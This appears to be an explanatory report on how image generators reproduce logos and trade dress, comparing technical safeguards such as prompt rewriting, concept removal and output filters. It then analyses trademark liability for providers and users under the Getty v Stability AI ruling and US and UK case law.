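Unlike a character, which fills much of a picture, a logo may cover only a few percent of it. *LU-500* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests logos directly with 9,584 prompts about Fortune Global 500 companies. About half are requests for the logo, and the rest are descriptions of a product, shop or advertisement where it would naturally appear. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew the right logo for more than 95% of the original prompts.

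They compared negative prompts with SLD and SEGA, which also steer the picture away from a concept during generation, and with their own rewriting method, ProLU. ProLU uses three language-model agents: one removes brand cues from the prompt, another checks whether the edit went too far or not far enough, and a third looks for leftover references. The table covers prompts that ask for a logo. Both columns use CLIP embeddings to compare the picture before and after, so a good method would score low in the first column and high in the second.

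| Method | Similarity of the logo area | Similarity of the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| SEGA, weakest setting | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| SEGA, strongest setting | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Negative prompt | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| ProLU rewriting | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Every gain in the first column comes with a loss in the second. A designer who asked for a storefront may not mind getting a different one, but a designer who has already approved a composition will mind a change to it.

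Even in the best row, much of the branding remains. The researchers also scored how well the logo area matched the company's name, giving zero to any image in which their detector found no logo. Rewriting lowered this score only from 0.32 to 0.26. Unless the remaining logos matched the name better than the originals did, the detector must still have marked something as the logo in roughly four images out of five. Some of these may have been unrelated signs, because the detector picked whatever best fitted the words "logo" and the company's name.

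### Removing a brand from the model

Users of a downloadable model can switch off any filter around it, so a safeguard for such a model has to be in its weights. Concept removal, also called unlearning, trains a copy of the model to respond differently to one concept. In a common version, the original model supplies the training target for a prompt such as "Coca-Cola":

target = estimate without prompt − *η* × (estimate with brand − estimate without prompt)

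The copied model learns to move away from the brand wherever the original moved towards it, and *η* sets how strongly. Other methods redirect the brand to another concept. Using one of these, MACE, Malarz and colleagues mapped Audi to "car" and Coca-Cola to "beverage".

They tested a range of methods on the UNBRANDING prompts, training a separate version of the model for each brand. Alongside brand presence, they measured fidelity, a VLM's rating of how well the objects, shapes and layout survive, with a zero for any image whose CLIP embedding has drifted too far from the original's. The overall score weights the two equally:

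score = ½ × fidelity + ½ × (1 − brand presence)

The table shows a selection. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the score an unmodified model would get, assuming that an image compared with itself has full fidelity.

| Model and method | Presence before | Presence after | Fidelity | Score | Score if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDD | 43.7% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 50.8% | 78.2% |
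| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESDx | 46.8% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| SDXL, ESDu | 58.4% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| SDXL, UCE | 53.7% | 32.0% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 73.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev, ESDx | 74.7% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 47.8% | 62.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev, EraseAnything | 69.7% | 57.7% | 71.2% | 56.7% | 65.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, told to avoid the brand | 74.7% | 73.2% | 83.1% | 55.0% | 62.7% |

No method scored above 67%. SDD cut brand presence to 1.08% but mostly destroyed the images, keeping only 2.63% of their fidelity. When FLUX.1-dev was told to avoid the brand, the brand still appeared in 73.22% of images.

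By this score, the unchanged model beats every method in the table. That result depends as much on the equal weighting as on the methods. A packaging company would accept a different-looking bottle to avoid a lawsuit, so it would give brand removal more weight. UCE on SDXL scores higher than the unchanged model once brand removal counts for more than about 61% of the score.

The fidelity rating is also awkward for trade dress because the VLM is instructed to ignore a missing logo but mark down changes in geometry. A method that correctly redesigned a BMW's grille would therefore lose points.

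Newer work reports better results, but on a narrower test. In *Obliviate*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) removed Coca-Cola from three models that build images piece by piece. The brand appeared in 88 to 99% of images before removal and in 0.18%, 4.14% and 5.22% afterwards. Negative prompts left it in 58 to 74%. General image quality changed little. However, three VLMs judged by majority vote whether the logo was visible, so an unlabelled bottle with the famous outline could have passed.

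Removal depended heavily on how the target was worded. "Coca-Cola logo" worked, but a description of flowing white script on a red background left the brand in 20 to 91% of images. If a company is too new for the model to recognize its name, someone who wants to remove its mark would have only a description to use.

A provider worried about trademarks would want to remove thousands of brands, but removing many at once looks harder still. In a preliminary test with everyday objects, Shakibania and colleagues removed one or two kinds completely. When they tried to remove three, four and five kinds, the average detection rate for those objects rose to 12%, 25% and 48%.

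Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe a way to remove unwanted content without retraining the model. Users supply keywords and example pictures for each unwanted concept, along with a safe alternative, and the method steers only the affected part of the image towards that alternative. A deployer could add a new mark by adding an entry, perhaps pairing three stripes with a plain shoe. Most of the published tests concern nudity, violence and similar content. Kil and colleagues also found that common yes-or-no safety classifiers often classify meaningless noise as safe, so they added a separate label for images that no longer show what the user asked for. Buyers comparing removal tools should insist on a similar check.

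### Designing from a closed vocabulary

*DOGS* prevents brand names from reaching the generator by replacing the user's prompt with a structured design:

1. Software reads the brief and fills in slots for the subject, layout, typography, colours and so on. Each slot accepts only entries from a fixed design vocabulary, which contains no trademark names, so any brand name drops out.
2. A trained sampler fills the empty slots. It draws on a network of 3,312 design elements and records of how often they occur together in about 61,000 real logos.
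3. A template turns the finished design into a prompt, and an ordinary image generator draws it.

During training, the sampler earned rewards for logos that were recognisable, attractive and original. The originality part was

originality = ½ × (1 − highest similarity to any logo in the collection) + ½ × rarity of the design's combinations

The first half compares images by their CLIP embeddings. The second half favours pairs of elements that seldom appear together.

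The table gives the average lift, or extra similarity to the real brand's logo, in the 100-brand infringement test. None of the brands were in the training collection. The rewriting row gives the result for the best ordinary rewriting method when the prompt names the brand.

| Generator and method | Brand named | Company described | Visual cues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Lightning, original prompt | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
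| SDXL-Lightning, best rewriting | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SDXL-Lightning, DOGS | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, original prompt | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, best rewriting | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, DOGS | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DOGS helps most when the user names a brand. Ordinary rewriting did about as well as DOGS on prompts that only describe a company or a design, which are closer to an honest brief. Logos made with DOGS also rated about as high for recognisability and looks as those from the original prompts.

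A business using this approach would still need to search the trademark register, so the paper goes too far in concluding that no filter is needed afterwards. Even with an average lift of 0.02, about four in 100 logos could be close copies. The originality reward shaped the sampler during training, but nothing compares each finished logo with existing marks. The collection of 61,000 logos is also about 2% of the size of the UK register.

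### Checking the finished image

An output filter runs a detector on each picture and blocks, repairs or regenerates any that the detector flags. Painting out a logo is a quick repair, but it leaves trade dress such as BMW's grille in place.

TRIM, a system by Wang and colleagues, generates an image normally and gives it to GPT-4V, a vision-language model, with a list of protected characters. If GPT-4V finds one of them, TRIM generates a second image with that character's name as the negative prompt. Checking the first image identifies which character to avoid. In a test on SDXL, using prompts that described characters without naming them, five people judged whether the images resembled the characters. The share that did fell from 93.8% to 6.4% for Superman and from 50.8% to 1.6% for Batman. The average score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 31.67 to 29.71. Some of that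 drop is unavoidable, because a prompt that describes Superman fits a picture of Superman best.

Regenerating flagged images makes a detector's false alarms less disruptive. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of brand-free images, a tool that refuses flagged images turns away one in five harmless requests, while a tool that regenerates them uses about 20% more computing but always returns an image. However, TRIM returns the second image without checking it, and lists of protected names usually omit small brands.

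Human review has to wait until someone picks an image to use. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 18 billion AI-generated images in a year, or about 49 million a day. At a minute each, checking them all would take roughly 100,000 people working eight hours every day. A designer choosing one logo from forty can easily spend a minute checking the chosen one.

### What providers disclose

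Hoag and colleagues found in March 2026 that developers typically published little about how they handle intellectual property, less than about nudity or toxic content. Google's guidelines for its Imagen models described safeguards for celebrities that apply to both prompts and images. In the tests, however, superheroes were the only category that Imagen 3 and 4 refused more than 5% of the time.

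OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 lists five safety measures, and only the description of prompt rewriting specifically mentions intellectual property. GPT Image 1, a later OpenAI model, returned logos far more often than DALL·E 3 in the same tests, so the card is a poor guide to how DALL·E 3's successors behave.

Other details of these filters have to be inferred from how the models behave. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones across all categories. None of the descriptions named the character, celebrity or company, so the filter probably does more than match names. However, Titan refused almost no logo prompts. Models from the same company had similar refusal rates, which suggests that they share filters. Shakibania and colleagues cite FLUX.2 as a recent release that reflects concept removal, but do not say whether the removed concepts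 included brands.

Commercial systems seldom give a reason for a refusal, so a designer usually can't tell whether a brand caused it, or which one. A message naming the brand would explain the refusal and warn the designer that the same brief might produce a near-copy in a tool with weaker filters.

### Overblocking

Many people have lawful reasons to show a mark. A drinks company may want a mock-up of its own can, and a printer may have a football club's licence to print its shirts. A newspaper can illustrate a story about a car maker with a picture of one of its cars, since readers are unlikely to think the car maker published the paper. Parody often depends on the audience recognising the target.

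The tests of these safeguards all count a missing logo or character as a success, even when the user has the right to use it. On He and colleagues' measure of user satisfaction, a generic cartoon mouse would score well even if Disney's own marketing department had asked for Mickey Mouse.

Some arguments for stricter filters rest on company policy rather than trademark law. Malarz and colleagues motivate their benchmark partly with companies' policies on how films and advertisements portray their products, and show generated images of a burning Tesla and of a hacker using Apple equipment. A company can impose such a policy on partners who agree to it, but not on a news site that uses the Tesla image in a report on battery fires. A seller who used the same image to disparage a rival's cars might face a claim for harm to reputation, at least in the UK, but a filter cannot reliably distinguish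 the two uses from the image alone.

Overblocking hinders a brand owner less when it needs a logo than when it needs a distinctive bottle. The owner can generate a plain can and paste in its official logo, which is safer anyway because generators distort logos. A distinctive bottle is harder to add afterwards because its shape affects the reflections, the shadows and the hand holding it.

A deployer can ask a customer for a registration number or a licence and then relax the prompt and output filters for that account and that mark. Concept removal takes the brand out of the model's weights, so even the brand's owner cannot generate it unless the provider keeps a second version of the model.

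## When the model provider is liable

A provider that can filter a logo out of its training images has some control over whether its model draws that logo. In November 2025 the English High Court relied partly on this control when it held Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, liable for infringing trademarks that users had not asked the model to draw. Getty Images, which brought the case, won on only a few images, and unlike most brand owners, it sells pictures, as Stability does. In the US, a provider can be liable for infringing a mark directly or for knowingly helping someone else infringe it.

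### What Getty Images had to prove

Getty Images and its iStock site license pictures, which they display with the site's name as a watermark. Customers who pay get a copy without it. Stable Diffusion's training data included pictures from both sites, and the model sometimes drew the watermarks on its own images.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), Getty dropped much of its case during the trial, including its claim over the training itself, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court rejected the rest of the copyright claim and upheld part of the trademark claim.

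Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its marks. The ruling therefore covers only watermarks that appeared when the prompt didn't include those marks, and it doesn't decide who is responsible when a user asks for a logo by name.

For each version of the model, Getty had to show only that a watermark had probably appeared on at least one image generated in the UK, because Stability had not argued that the numbers were too small to matter.

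### Who answered for which version

Stability was not liable for every copy of Stable Diffusion. CompVis, a research group at a Munich university, led the work on version 1 and published it in August 2022 on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, two sites for sharing code and models. Stability supplied the computing power, helped with development, announced the release and linked to the pages.

Smith held that this did not make Stability responsible for the downloads. The links only told people where to find the model, and the licence named two researchers "and contributors" as copyright owners. Funding or even commissioning someone else's release is not direct infringement in English law. Getty might have argued that Stability and the researchers were jointly liable, but it had expressly ruled out that argument.

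Stability was responsible for version 1 where it ran the model on its own computers and offered access through an API, which lets other software request images, or through DreamStudio, a website for ordinary users. It also accepted responsibility for version 2, SDXL and version 1.6, which it released itself.

A company can therefore avoid direct liability for a model it paid for if someone else publishes it. A deployer that builds the same model into a paid service would find it harder to avoid liability, because its position would be much like Stability's with DreamStudio.

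### How often the watermarks appeared

Nobody measured how often watermarks appeared. Getty's experiments looked for prompts that would produce a watermark, and the expert witnesses agreed that they probably overstated how common watermarks were. Emma Varty, a solicitor at Getty's law firm, ran captions copied from Getty's websites, captions reworded by ChatGPT and prompts she made up. The table counts the watermarked images from these experiments that Getty relied on, but doesn't show how many attempts each version needed.

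| Version | Copied or reworded captions | Prompts with "news photo" | Prompts with "vector art" | Other made-up prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SDXL and 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three "vector art" images, one each from versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, carried the iStock watermark, and all the others carried Getty's. The zeros in the last row came from 2,600 attempts. Separate copyright experiments did produce one watermarked image from SDXL and three from version 1.6, all using copied or reworded captions as prompts.

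Smith gave no weight to the prompts based on Getty captions because she found no evidence that ordinary users of Stable Diffusion write such prompts. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched five or more words of a Getty caption. Users of Getty's own image generator copied captions at least 15 times as often.

Stability's main experiment used 1,000 prompts that real users had written for version 1, with four images per prompt on each of four versions. None of the images had a watermark. The experts thought this test probably understated the problem, because the prompts came from a collection that leaned towards artists. The test was also small. If a model put a watermark on one image in 10,000, a test of 4,000 images would contain no watermarks about two times in three. At that rate, the 170 million images that DreamStudio users had reportedly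 made by October 2022 would include about 17,000 with watermarks.

The rate of watermarks also depended heavily on the prompt. Before the first release, a Stability employee reported a watermark in about one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. A user who asked version 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden saw something like Getty's watermark on half the results. Another user found a prompt that produced the iStock watermark on well over half.

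### Whether the findings rest on real UK use

They rest on an inference. Getty accepted that none of the watermarked images it had collected from ordinary users was shown to have been made in the UK. The only person proved to have generated one there was Varty, who did it for the lawsuit. Smith reached her finding in four steps:

1. Ordinary users somewhere had got watermarks from versions 1 and 2.1 without trying to.
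2. Nothing suggested that the model behaves differently in the UK.
3. People do type "vector art" and "news photo", and those words produced watermarks in Varty's tests.
4. Stability conceded that version 1 had produced watermarks worldwide to a "non-trivial" extent, and that version 2.1 could do so without contrivance.

She concluded that at least one UK user of versions 1.2 to 1.4, and at least one user of each release of version 2, had probably seen a watermark. The finding is about real use, but it is not based on evidence from an actual UK customer. The third step is the weakest for "news photo", since the only example of an ordinary user typing those words into Stable Diffusion was someone making a picture of Donald Trump behind bars with version 1.5, which was not part of the case.

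Stability held better evidence in the more than 243 million images made by DreamStudio users. Its lawyers said that copying them would take 472 hours and storing them would be extremely expensive, and Getty did not pursue the images. A random sample of a few thousand might have given both sides an actual rate.

The same reasoning did not apply to SDXL and version 1.6. Stability's internal messages from March 2023 show that SDXL was still drawing watermarks during development, and one employee reported them in every other image from an early build. Staff treated this as a reason to delay the launch and worked on removing watermarks from the training data. After the launch, Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter but found no example from an ordinary user.

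### Why Stability used the marks

Under UK and EU law, a company uses a sign only if it does so in its own commercial communication. This requires active behaviour and some control, direct or indirect, over the act. Stability relied on four decisions of the EU's Court of Justice in which a company had escaped liability on this ground.

| Case | What the company did | Why it did not use the mark |
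|---|---|---|
| *Google France* | Sold search advertisements triggered by brand names | It only created the technical conditions for advertisers to use the names |
| *L'Oréal v eBay* | Ran a marketplace where others listed branded goods | The sellers used the marks |
| *Daimler* | Asked for old advertisements naming Mercedes-Benz to be taken down | Other websites kept the advertisements up against its wishes |
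| *Coty* | Amazon stored perfume for another seller | It did not itself aim to sell the perfume |

Smith held that Stability had done more than any of these companies. It made the model available and, from version 2 onwards, chose the training data and any filters. The watermarks appeared because Getty's pictures were in that data, and only Stability could have removed those pictures. It also charged for DreamStudio and the API, and checked images on both services before returning them.

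Stability argued that the user is in control because each image is generated from a prompt. Its barrister conceded under questioning that complete control was an overstatement. Getty's expert witness, Hany Farid, contrasted the model with Photoshop, where the artist places every pixel. A Stable Diffusion user can add detail to the prompt, but loses control over the result after pressing the button to generate it.

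Stability weakened its own position by insisting that nobody wants a watermark, because it spoils the picture. Smith found it difficult to see how users could control something they neither asked for nor wanted. She applied this reasoning even to people who ran version 2 on their own computers, although Stability had less control over their images.

She also had to decide whether people would take the watermark as a sign of where the image came from. Stability argued that users know how these models work and would dismiss it as a glitch. Smith accepted that skilled users, who download the model or write software for the API, would not think Getty had supplied the picture. But many would assume Getty had licensed its photographs for training. She thought a significant proportion of DreamStudio's less technical users might believe the picture itself came from Getty.

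The evidence of real confusion was thin. In October 2022 a US user wrote to Getty asking whether images with the iStock watermark were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed its material. When Getty replied that there was no connection, the user answered, "I kind of assumed as much". Smith still read the first message as a sign of real confusion. She wasn't troubled by the lack of other examples, because people who get an unwanted watermark usually throw the picture away.

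### The findings by version and mark

Getty had to prove likely confusion for any watermark that was not identical to its registered mark, and the model generates each watermark anew, often with garbled letters.

| Version | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1, downloaded from the researchers' pages | Stability not responsible | Stability not responsible |
| 1, through Stability's own services | Infringed, with an identical sign and also through likely confusion | Probably appeared in the UK, but no infringement found |
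| 2.0 and 2.1 | Claim failed, with no evidence of real use | Not identical, but version 2.1 infringed through likely confusion |
| SDXL and 1.6 | Claim failed, with no evidence of real use | Claim failed, with no evidence of real use |

The clearest Getty watermark generated by an ordinary user was on a picture of a Japanese temple garden and seemed to read "imaiges". Smith held that a reasonably attentive person would notice the extra letter, so the sign was not identical to Getty's mark, though it was still similar enough to confuse people.

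Getty had an image of Barack Obama with a near-perfect watermark, but it did not count because Varty had made it with a copied caption. After seeing the draft judgment, Getty asked the judge to consider 17 more "news photo" images. She refused because Getty's lawyers had made no arguments about them at the trial. This is partly why she had no specific example for version 1, even though Getty's watermark had probably appeared in the UK on images from that version.

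The finding of an identical iStock mark rests on one picture of spaceships that Varty made with version 1.2. Getty ran its version 1 tests on downloaded copies of the model, so the picture apparently came through a route for which Stability was not responsible. Smith still treated the picture as typical of what users of Stability's own services would have seen. She also said nobody could know how many similar watermarks UK users had generated. Each image needs its own assessment, and a badly smudged watermark might not infringe.

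### Why the result may not extend to other brands

Getty sells pictures and, in effect, so does a company that charges for an image generator. iStock's registration covers downloadable digital illustrations, and Smith held that Stable Diffusion's "vector art" images fall in that category. A sportswear company's registrations, by contrast, typically cover clothes and shoes.

People also read a watermark as a statement about who owns the picture, which they don't usually do with a logo within the scene. At the trial, a Getty marketing executive agreed that a news photograph on Getty's website showing an Intel sign would not make anyone think they were dealing with Intel. Smith accepted this but thought a watermark was very different.

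She also distinguished *Trebor Bassett v The FA* (1997), which concerned collectable cards showing footballers in England shirts with the three lions badge. The judge in that case held that the card company was not using the badge as a trademark. A generated picture of a runner in Nike shoes looks closer to those cards than to Getty's watermarks, so Nike would probably have trouble showing that the provider had used its mark for pictures. A provider that advertised its generator with such images would be taking a greater risk.

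Liability is harder to determine when a generator is sold as a logo maker, because customers put the logos on their own goods and the provider doesn't usually know what those goods are.

### Why the reputation claim failed

The owner of a well-known mark does not have to prove confusion or related goods, so this claim may appeal to other brands. Getty's marks had the necessary reputation, and Stability did not dispute that a clear watermark would call them to mind. But Getty still had to show one of the three injuries, and that consumers had changed their behavior or were seriously likely to. Smith could infer such a change from the circumstances but would not speculate about it.

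Getty argued in its written case that its marks would lose distinctiveness because people would generate pictures similar to its own to avoid paying for them. Smith pointed out that anyone who tried this and got a watermark would only have swapped one unusable picture for another. At trial, Getty argued that large numbers of watermarked images would weaken its marks, but it had no estimate of how many there were.

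Getty's evidence of harm to its reputation included 19 watermarked images of a pop star, many showing her partly undressed. Varty had made them with "news photo" prompts in at least 1,000 attempts. Smith thought such images could cause real harm if they reached the public, but nobody had found one outside the lawsuit. She reasoned that ordinary users would have complained about a pornographic picture with Getty's name on it, though not about one that was merely spoiled. Getty also objected to poor-quality pictures that appeared to come from its photographers, but lost on that point for lack of evidence about how often they occurred.

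The unfair advantage claim failed because Stability gained nothing from the watermarks. Users discarded the images, and the company had tried to remove the watermarks from version 2 onwards.

The trademark owner would have a better argument that the provider profits from near-copies if customers liked them. Aldi's lemon cider benefited from looking like Thatchers', and a packaging tool might similarly attract customers because its designs look like famous brands. The owner would still need evidence of how often the tool produces such designs, and a random sample of outputs would probably be more persuasive than a collection of the worst ones.

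### The appeals

In December 2025, the judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025) refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. Stability argued that the evidence could not support a finding of UK use and that she had misjudged how consumers would see a watermark. She saw no real prospect of success on either point. A company refused permission this way can still ask the Court of Appeal for it.

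The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright, where the question is whether a model can be an "infringing copy" if it doesn't store the pictures it was trained on. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists that appeal as pending in its tracker of AI lawsuits. The copyright question does not affect the trademark findings.

The ruling has little practical effect on Stability, which by December 2025 had retired all the versions concerned and given the court a voluntary undertaking about its future conduct. Other High Court judges will usually follow it, but they don't have to.

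### Direct infringement in the US

To prove infringement, a US trademark owner must show that the defendant used the mark in commerce, in connection with selling, distributing or advertising goods or services, in a way that is likely to cause confusion.

American courts have read "use in commerce" more broadly than the EU's court reads "use". In *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009), the Second Circuit held that Google used a computer repair company's name in commerce by recommending and selling it to advertisers as a search term. The EU's court reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts a year later. But in *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU* (2005), the Second Circuit found no use where software triggered pop-up advertisements using a company's web address kept in a hidden list.

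A model's learned representation of a logo seems closer to the hidden list because customers never see it, while a logo in an image returned to a paying customer is much closer to what Google did. The trademark owner must still prove confusion, and a customer who asks for a picture of a branded shoe is unlikely to think the shoe company made the picture.

Under US law, a business that only prints marks for others, and does so innocently, also does not owe damages, though the trademark owner can get an order against future printing. A provider could argue that it is in the same position when a customer generates a label. The comparison is imperfect, because a printer receives the finished design from the customer, while a generator creates it.

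The closest US ruling on generative AI concerns text. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, news publishers sued Cohere, which sells language models, alleging that its software made up articles and presented them under the publishers' names. In November 2025 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss the trademark claims. She had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling only allows the claims to go ahead. Like Getty, the publishers sell the kind of thing that the model produces, and a false byline misleads readers about where an article came from.

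Getty is also suing Stability in the US for trademark infringement and dilution over the watermarks, and for copyright infringement. Getty filed the case in Delaware in 2023 and moved it to a federal court in California in August 2025. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*, reported that the US case was continuing after the English ruling. The US court can consider use in America directly, so Getty will not need the chain of inferences it needed in London.

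### What a provider must know

A provider that does not use a mark itself may still be liable in the US for helping someone who does. This is contributory infringement, and the Supreme Court set out the test in *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982). Ives sold a heart and circulation drug in coloured capsules. Generic manufacturers copied the colours, and some pharmacists put Ives's brand name on bottles of the generic version. The Court held that a manufacturer is responsible for infringement by others in two situations:

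- It intentionally induces them to infringe.
- It continues to supply its product to someone whom it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing.

*Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) applied the test to an online service. eBay knew in general that many of the "Tiffany" jewels sold on its site were counterfeit, and it removed listings that Tiffany reported. The Second Circuit held that eBay had to know which listings were infringing or would infringe, so its general knowledge was not enough to make it liable. The court added that a company that suspects infringement can't avoid liability by deliberately looking away.

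If a trademark owner writes to the provider of an image generator that its model can draw the owner's logo, the letter would probably give the provider only general knowledge of infringement. The provider faces much greater legal risk if the letter identifies a customer who uses the tool to make labels for counterfeit handbags and the provider keeps serving that customer. Someone must also have infringed with the provider's help, and a designer who deletes a near-copy probably hasn't infringed.

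The test is hard to apply to downloadable models. Once someone has a copy, the provider supplies nothing further and cannot cut off access. Inducement is then the more promising claim, for instance if the provider advertised the model as a way to imitate particular brands. The artists suing Midjourney rely partly on the company's promotion of a list of names to imitate.

In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict, later set aside, against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were sharing pirated music. The Court held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored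 the service to it.

*Cox* is a copyright decision and did not overrule *Inwood*, so the trademark test still binds lower courts, including the part about continuing to supply a known infringer. But the reasoning in *Cox* is unhelpful to trademark owners, because the Court rejected roughly that kind of liability for Cox. Defendants therefore have a reason to ask courts to bring the two tests together. However, in a 1984 copyright case involving Sony, the Court stressed that copyright and trademark law differ. It considered *Inwood* the narrower test then, but since *Cox*, *Inwood* has been the broader one.

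### Whether the user alone uses the mark

The best argument for providers is that creating a sign is not in itself infringement, as Smith herself accepted, and that the harm comes when someone puts the sign in front of buyers. The user chooses the name, the goods and the country of sale, and can search the register before launch. The provider knows none of this and gives every customer the same service. If it were liable anyway, it would have a strong incentive to block marks that many customers are entitled to show.

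This argument is persuasive when the user asks for the brand. Someone who types "Adidas logo on a black hoodie" has chosen the mark, and the provider's role resembles that of Google or eBay in the European cases. Under the English approach, the provider would still have trained the model and sold access to it, but Getty's strongest point, that nobody had asked for the mark, would no longer apply.

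The argument is much weaker when the user didn't ask for the mark. The user may not recognise it if it belongs to a small company, and the provider chose the training data and can add a filter. More than one company can infringe the same mark, so holding the provider liable does not excuse a business that then prints the logo.

A provider that controls the resemblance may still not be liable. When a designer asks for a cola in a glass bottle and gets the Coke bottle, the provider has more control over that resemblance than the designer does. But the designer is unlikely to think that Coca-Cola made the picture or licensed the generator. A direct claim against the provider would probably fail on confusion in either country, and in the UK a reputation claim would need the kind of evidence that Getty lacked. Coca-Cola would have a much simpler case against a drinks company that put the bottle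 on sale.

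## When the designer or business using the output is liable

Coca-Cola would find it easier to sue a drinks company that sold cola in a generated near-copy of its bottle, because the company chose the bottle, marketed it to cola buyers, and has sales figures showing what it earned. The company may not have meant to copy the bottle, but its intent affects how much it pays more than whether it infringed.

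### Liability without intent

Good faith is no defence in the US, according to National Law Review, or in the UK and EU, according to Maucher Jenkins. This is because the confusion test protects buyers, and an accidental resemblance misleads them as much as a deliberate one.

In *When AI Tools Generate Liability* (2025), the US law firm Rutan & Tucker warns that "the robot did it" is not a defence, and that blaming the company behind the tool at most adds a second defendant.

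Intent matters more when a court decides what the business must pay.

| Remedy | Seller who didn't know | Seller who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop, US and UK | Available | Available |
| Seller's profits, US confusion claim | Possible | More likely |
| Money for dilution, US | Not available | Available if the seller wilfully traded on the mark or set out to harm it |
| Owner's legal fees, US | Rare | More likely, but only in exceptional cases |
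| Damages, UK | Available | Available, and the court also weighs the seller's unfair profits |

The US entry on profits is based on *Romag v. Fossil* (2020). The Supreme Court held in that case that a trademark owner can recover an infringer's profits without proving that the infringement was wilful, although the infringer's state of mind remains an important consideration.

A recent case shows how much a false claim of independent creation can cost. Van Leeuwen sued Rebel Creamery in 2021 over the look of its pastel pints. Rebel said it designed its packaging in 2017 and first heard of Van Leeuwen a year later, in a meeting with the grocery chain Wegmans (Fortune, 2026). Judge Eric Komitee found that the founders had "clearly fabricated" this story. In July 2026 he ordered Rebel to hand over $23.785 million in profits, stop selling the pints in that packaging and redesign it completely (ArentFox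 Schiff, *What Do Pastel Ice Cream Pints Cost?*, 2026). Rebel filed for bankruptcy within a month.

Van Leeuwen had asked for $36.4 million, but the court reduced the award to account for the third of Rebel's sales that went to shoppers looking specifically for keto-friendly ice cream. If the founders' story had been true, Rebel could still have infringed, but the judge would have had less reason to take so much of its profit.

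### Agencies, printers and marketplaces

A design agency doesn't usually sell the drink, so the brand owner has to show that the agency helped someone else infringe. If the agency supplies a service rather than a product, US law also requires it to have direct control and monitoring of the means of infringement, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Generative AI in Fashion Design Complicates Trademark Ownership* (2024). An agency that only delivers a label file has little control over how the file is used. An agency that also runs the advertising is more exposed to liability, because advertising goods under a mark can itself infringe.

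In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered when people who help a company infringe a trademark are personally liable. Two directors ran a company that sold clothes under a polo club logo too similar to another polo club's mark. The company was liable whatever it knew, but the Court held that the directors were liable only if they knew the essential facts that made the sales wrongful. The same rule would protect the founder of a small drinks company, and probably its agency, from personal liability until somebody told them about the earlier mark.

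Printers have less protection in the UK than in the US, where an innocent printer owes no damages. Since 2019, the UK's Trade Marks Act has treated putting a similar sign on labels or packaging as infringement in its own right if there is a risk that someone will use the labels or packaging for infringing goods. The printer does not need to know about the earlier mark to infringe. A company that only fills cans may be safer. In *Frisdranken Winters v Red Bull* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bottler did not "use" the signs on cans its customer had supplied, although the signs resembled Red Bull's.

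Shops that buy the drink and resell it are using the sign themselves, so they face the same claim as the company that made it. A marketplace that only hosts other sellers' listings usually doesn't face that claim, as the *eBay* cases established. The Court of Justice narrowed that protection in *Louboutin v Amazon* (2022), holding that a marketplace may itself be using a mark if its presentation leads shoppers to think it is the seller, for instance by showing its own offers and other sellers' in a uniform way.

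### Parody and artistic expression

A designer might argue that a generated image is art or a joke. *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023) sharply limited that argument for anything used as a brand. VIP sold a squeaky dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle. It replaced "Jack Daniel's" with "Bad Spaniels" and the line about Tennessee whiskey with "The Old No. 2 on your Tennessee Carpet."

VIP relied on the *Rogers* test, which a federal appeals court in New York devised in 1989 for a film whose title mentioned Ginger Rogers. Under that test, a trademark owner who sues over an expressive work loses early unless the use of the mark has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the test does not apply when a seller uses the mark to identify its own goods, as VIP acknowledged doing. The ordinary confusion test then applies,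 and the joke counts only as a reason buyers might not be confused. The Court also held that the dilution statute's exception for parody doesn't cover a parody used as a brand.

The case went back to Arizona, where a federal judge decided in January 2025 that the toy was unlikely to confuse anyone. Jack Daniel's still won, because linking its whiskey with dog excrement harmed the brand's reputation.

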